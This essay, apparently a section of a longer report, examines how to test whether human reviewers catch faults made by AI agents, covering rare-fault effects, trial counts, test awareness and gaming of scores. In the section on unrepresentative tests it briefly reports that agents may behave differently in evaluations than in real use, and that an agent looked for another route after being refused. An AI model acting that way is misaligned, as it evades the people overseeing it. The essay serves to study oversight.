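People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

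The effect also seems to occur among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied radiologists who screen for breast cancer. According to *Is the human brain wired to miss breast cancer*, a report in the radiology press, they gradually added 50 cases with confirmed cancer and 50 without cancer to a clinic's normal workload. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a separate session, so half of the cases they read were cancers. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* (2013) reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session.

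Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the separate session also took radiologists away from their clinical work. One of the researchers suggests in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity could account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. The article also warns that the 30% does not measure the hospital's overall performance, because the team chose these cases for the experiment.

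*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis of such experiments, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (c in signal detection theory rose), but their ability to tell targets from other objects (d') did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The average shift may be an overestimate, since smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis.

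A shift in c alone can greatly reduce the hit rate. The reviewer in the earlier example had H = 80%, F = 10%, d' = 2.12 and c = 0.22. If the rarity of faults raises c to 1.0 and leaves d' unchanged, the reviewer will stop only 52% of the faulty requests and 2% of the sound ones. A test with many faults would therefore overstate this reviewer's hit rate in ordinary work by 28 percentage points.

Rarity changes what the company gets from the reviewer, even if the reviewer's behaviour stays the same. The next table shows this for 1,000 requests, with H = 80% and F = 10% throughout.

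| Share of faulty requests | Faults caught | False stops | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | about 100 | 0.8% |

In the last row, the reviewer stops about 125 sound requests for every faulty one. A finance manager who has to look into each stop will soon lose patience and complain to the reviewer.

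Raising c may therefore be sensible when faults are rare. In 10,000 requests with ten faults, raising c from 0.22 to 1.0 avoids about 800 false stops and lets about three more faults through. If nearly 300 false stops harm the company more than one missed fault does, the reviewer with the lower hit rate is the better one to have. The company needs to estimate both harms before it treats a low hit rate as a failure of attention.

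Rarity could also make a particular supervisor either more or less likely to flag a problem. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and they think such experiments may overstate the prevalence effect for jobs with little feedback. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rare, people began to include more doubtful items in it, which is the opposite effect. A payment reviewer also has to classify, deciding whether an action exceeds a task, and seldom finds out whether an approved request was sound. Such a reviewer might start to see overreach in harmless requests.

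Few of the experiments in the synthesis used rates below 1%, although many real faults are rarer than that. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* partly fills this gap with data from millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security, in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but found the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27% of cases. Players of a game have little reason to be thorough, so a screener at work might do better. But the result suggests that the rarity of each kind of fault matters, as well as the overall fault rate. For example, an agent that makes mistakes in 2% of its requests may make 40 kinds of mistake, each in one request out of 2,000.

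A tester can account for the rarity of real faults by injecting test faults at the same rate, provided reviewers handle enough requests. At a rate of 0.1%, it takes 100,000 requests to test 100 faults. A team of 100 reviewers who each handle 200 requests a day would finish in a week, but one reviewer would need about two years. A small company could instead run the test at two higher rates, such as 10% and 2%, to see whether the hit rate drops as faults become rarer, though this would not show how far it drops at 0.1%. Testing 50 faults at the 2% rate would take one reviewer about two and a half weeks.

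The test should also let people take back a decision if the job does. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that many misses occur because people get used to answering "nothing there" and respond too fast, and that they catch these mistakes when they can correct their last answer. Haste probably isn't the full explanation, because *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes an earlier experiment in which people still missed rare targets more often when researchers made them wait before responding. Still, if the payment software has a "recall" button, a test without one will count some misses that the reviewer would have corrected.

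### The first fault after long reliable service

Supervisors may be especially likely to miss the first fault after a long period without any, which researchers call the first-failure effect. Unlike the prevalence effect, it depends on the supervisor's history with one system. If two reviewers face the same fault rate, the one who has never seen the agent go wrong may be more likely to miss its next fault.

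Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, gave each participant one automation failure in a 30-minute session. In two of the three task conditions, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. In the third, timing made no difference.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently with both kinds. A reviewer who only approves payments might therefore do better in a test than a colleague who also answers the phone. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes another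 experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

A half-hour laboratory session only weakly reproduces long service. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error. An operator who works 2,000 hours a year would see one such failure every 5,000 years on average. Experiments cannot reproduce the expectations that such rare failures create, and it is unclear how much the effect grows between 20 minutes and 20 years.

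Most test results average over many faults, which hides how much more often reviewers miss the first one. Suppose reviewers miss 60% of the first faults they meet and 20% of later ones. If each reviewer gets 20 faults, the average miss rate is 22%, close to the 20% they would miss if the first fault were no harder than the rest. Reporting first faults separately requires no extra testing, but measuring their miss rate precisely requires many reviewers, because each can supply only one result. A company with 30 reviewers gets 30 results from its current staff, then has to wait for new recruits or a new AI system.

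### How many trials a claim needs

A supervisor who makes no mistakes in a short test may still make many at work. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testers usually set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

The result is the one-sided 95% upper bound, so any higher miss rate would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time.

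| Trials without a miss | Upper bound on the true miss rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

All 14 Halden crews eventually found the broken tube when the radiation readings were missing. Even if those crews fairly represent crews elsewhere, the result is compatible with almost one crew in five failing to find it.

A rule that allows no misses also fails many good supervisors. A team that misses one fault in 200 has half the miss rate that a 1% limit allows, but only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. Allowing one miss raises the required number of trials to 473. The tester must set the number of trials and allowed misses in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good makes it easier for a bad team to pass.

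These figures assume that trials are independent, but repeated trials on one person are not. A reviewer who never opens the supplier register will miss all 20 faults that can only be found there, so those 20 results show only one habit of one person. Trials also influence each other, because a reviewer who catches a fault will probably look harder for the next couple of hours.

Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how similar two results from the same person are. For the airport screeners, ρ was about 0.02. If 15 reviewers with a similar ρ each complete 20 trials without a miss, their 300 trials count as about 217 independent ones, and the upper bound is 1.4% instead of 1%. If one reviewer does all 300, they count as about 43 as evidence about the staff in general, and the bound is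 about 7%. With a ρ of 0.2, even the 15 reviewers' trials count as only about 63, and the bound is almost 5%. Testing many people briefly is therefore better than testing a few at length, unless the question concerns one individual.

Nuclear researchers have largely given up on observing error rates directly. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) in the Context of HRA Validation/Benchmarking* (Forester, Kolaczkowski and colleagues) explains that control-room crews recover from most of their errors, so even in demanding scenarios they mainly differ in how they succeed. To see enough failures, researchers would need tasks on which 20% to 50% of crews fail, and few realistic tasks are that hard. Instead, they compare the factors that analysts expect to help or hinder the crews with those that simulator staff observe, using the same form for both.

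The same approach would work for an AI system that rarely fails. Testers could record how close reviewers came to the deadline, whether they opened the register, and which part of the screen misled them. A dozen careful observations might reveal a bad screen long before the 299th trial. But they can't show that reviewers miss fewer than 1% of faults, and an expert has to interpret them.

### People who expect a test

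Knowing about a test can change how hard people try and what they expect to find. On effort, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* mentions an experiment in which filming participants improved their detection of targets overall but did not reduce the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. If this holds more widely, a test that supervisors know about will overstate how many faults they catch at work, but may still give a fair comparison between rare and common faults or between two screens.

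Expectations are harder to control. People who are told that a session is a test will assume it contains faults, so even at a realistic fault rate they may behave as if faults were common. The same paper concludes that extra "probe" targets with known answers improve detection of rare targets by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. Announcing a test could well have a similar effect without any probes.

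Keeping the timing of tests secret reduces both problems, but it requires deceiving the people being tested. Tests that used false orders and fake emails have shown that such deception harms trust and undermines consent. Secrecy also becomes harder to maintain as a company injects more faults, because its reviewers talk about them more.

A company can measure how knowing about a test affects reviewers by running extra trials. It could announce tests in some weeks and not in others, and randomly assign faults of equal difficulty to the two conditions. It would need about 200 faults in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 90% and 80%, and more if a few reviewers handle most of the faults. The company could then use the difference to decide how much to discount the results of its announced tests, which it could keep using for most purposes.

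### A test that does not resemble the job

Engineers who validate nuclear control rooms ask whether a test represents the real plant in four respects: the system, the task, the people and the measures of performance. A mismatch in any one of them can invalidate the result. The table applies these four criteria to tests of people who supervise AI systems.

| Part of the test | A mismatch in an actual study | A closer match | What it costs |
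|---|---|---|---|
| System | Halden crews used computer screens instead of their plant's panels | A working copy of the supervisor's own software | Testers must update the copy whenever the software changes |
| Task | Yan's participants handled one fictional day in about 11 minutes | A full shift with interruptions and other duties | Hours of paid time for each fault |
| People | Students made up 97% of the "nurses" | The staff who will use the AI | Fewer participants, and gaps in the rota |
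| Measures | Participants rated their concern about a patient | Whether the nurse calls a doctor, and when | Someone has to play the doctor |

Research on AI oversight is weakest in its tasks and measures. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that controlled studies mostly use artificial tasks in which people check an output, and rely on stand-ins for real performance. A developer who prevents an error by restricting the agent beforehand gets no credit in a test that starts with the finished output.

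The AI in a test can also be unrepresentative. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite evidence that agents may behave differently in real use than in evaluations. In a scripted simulation, the agent makes only the errors the testers wrote for it and never reacts to a refusal. But a developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed watched an agent look for another route after being refused.

It is unreasonable to demand that the tests be perfectly realistic. Forester and colleagues point out that analysts who assess a nuclear plant almost never have ideal information, so a method that gives sensible answers only under ideal conditions would not be reliable anyway. By the same reasoning, if a warning label helps reviewers on one screen size and not on another, the company has learned that the label is unreliable. They also conclude that no single experiment can settle whether a method is valid, and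 propose a series that introduces the relevant conditions one at a time. For the payment reviewer, this could mean a quiet test first, then one with a deadline, and then one with a deadline and a ringing phone. The series will take several times as long as a single test.

### When the AI model changes

A hit rate applies only to the combination of people, software and faults that was tested. When a supplier replaces the AI model, the agent may make new kinds of mistakes, make the old ones less often, or explain them more persuasively. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers checked answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Their tendency to become more confident after fruitless research may well persist with newer models, since it concerns how people treat a lack of evidence. But their 73% accuracy is weak evidence of how well people would check a model that fails on different questions.

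Gaube and colleagues point out that a model's performance can drift even if the model isn't replaced, and that companies now have less time between developing and deploying a system. If a test takes six months to prepare, its results could apply to an AI that nobody uses any more.

A better model can lower supervisors' test scores and still make the system safer. Suppose the old model gets 200 of 10,000 requests wrong and supervisors catch 80% of those errors, so 40 get through. The new model gets only 50 wrong, but supervisors have relaxed and catch half, so 25 get through. Fewer errors get through even though a test of the supervisors would show a steep decline. If they caught only 10% of the new model's errors, 45 would get through, which is worse than before. The two models break even when supervisors catch 20% of the new model's errors.

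After a model update, the company does not need to retest what has not changed, such as whether the finance manager answers the phone. It should rerun a fixed set of old faults to see whether the reviewers have changed, and add a sample of the new model's mistakes. The new sample takes the most work because somebody has to find those mistakes first.

Supervisors also change. Gaube and colleagues warn that working with AI can erode the expertise needed to supervise it, because people practise less. Reviewers who prepared payments by hand for ten years may pass a test that their successors would fail, even with the same model and the same screen.

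### When experts disagree about the correct response

If experts disagree about a case, a score on that case measures how closely the supervisor agrees with whoever wrote the answer key. The cancers in the mammography experiment avoid this problem because biopsies had confirmed them. But whether an assistant may call the airport without being asked is a matter of opinion. With that action removed from Yan's data, the approve-everything group allowed 32% of the overreach instead of 40%.

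Suppose two experienced purchasing managers judge 100 requests separately and agree on 80. If the company uses the first manager's answers as the key, the second manager scores 80%. A reviewer who also scores 80% is doing as well as an expert, but the report will list 20 errors. The company should therefore have at least two experts judge the cases and publish how often they agree next to the reviewers' scores. This doubles the cost of the experts' time. The company also cannot use the test to show that its reviewers perform above the experts' rate of agreement.

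Even specialists with the same professional background can dispute a tester's standard. Forester and colleagues expected some teams of nuclear analysts to reject the experimenters' success criteria, because the crews might approach the accident differently. They advise experimenters to check scenarios and criteria beforehand with people who know the plant. For an AI system, those people should include supervisors who do the job every day, since a manager may not know that the written procedure no longer works.

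Some disagreements concern what oversight is for. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and having the supervisor and AI together outperform either alone. A supervisor can meet the first aim and fail the third. The Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues adds that legal criteria alone can't settle how much oversight is sufficient, and that any threshold requires a normative judgment. The people who would suffer from a missed fault may choose a stricter threshold than the company would.

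Disputed cases are still worth keeping in a test if the tester reports them separately. Once the company writes a rule for one, that case has a correct answer and can count towards the score next time.

### Scores that become targets

A company that rewards supervisors for catching injected faults gives them a reason to get good at catching those faults in particular. The airport screeners' scores, for example, may have risen partly because they had seen the same images before. This can happen without cheating, because people's attention adapts to whatever the tester keeps showing them.

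*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* demonstrates this in an experiment with 160 students, who looked for two targets, a T and an O, among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary searches. The researchers then mixed in 50 probes, which always contained a target, and told participants whether they had found it. When every probe contained the same target, detection of that target improved the most, and detection of the other did not improve. When 20% of the probes contained the other target, participants found it slightly more often.

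A follow-up tracked the eye movements of 32 people. After frequent probes of one target, participants looked first at letters that resembled it. They did not inspect more letters in total before deciding no target was there, so the probes redirected their attention without making the search more thorough. Letters on a screen are much simpler than payment requests. But if a company's injected faults all involve new suppliers, reviewers will probably learn to look at the supplier's name, and the score will rise even though they miss altered bank details as often as before.

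Tests can inject many kinds of fault, but each kind then appears less often, so its detection improves less. Injecting cases may also improve detection less than adding a second person would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting "catch trials", which are cases with known targets, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

A supervisor can also raise the score by stopping more requests of every kind. Suppose a bonus for catching faults moves a reviewer from H = 80% and F = 10% to H = 95% and F = 32%. If one request in 1,000 is faulty, the company gets about 220 extra false stops per 1,000 requests and catches about one more fault per 6,700 requests. Any reward should therefore also depend on false stops.

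To find out whether a rising score reflects real improvement, testers can reserve some kinds of fault, which they never use in training or feedback and inject only occasionally. If the score rises for the familiar faults but stays flat for the reserved ones, reviewers have only learned to catch the faults they were trained on. Once reviewers discover a reserved fault, they will tell each other about it, and testers will have to invent another. Testers also have to stay silent for a while after a reviewer misses a reserved fault, even though that reviewer may miss a real one of the same kind the next day. For faults that could seriously hurt someone, it is better to tell the reviewer at once and accept a less informative score.
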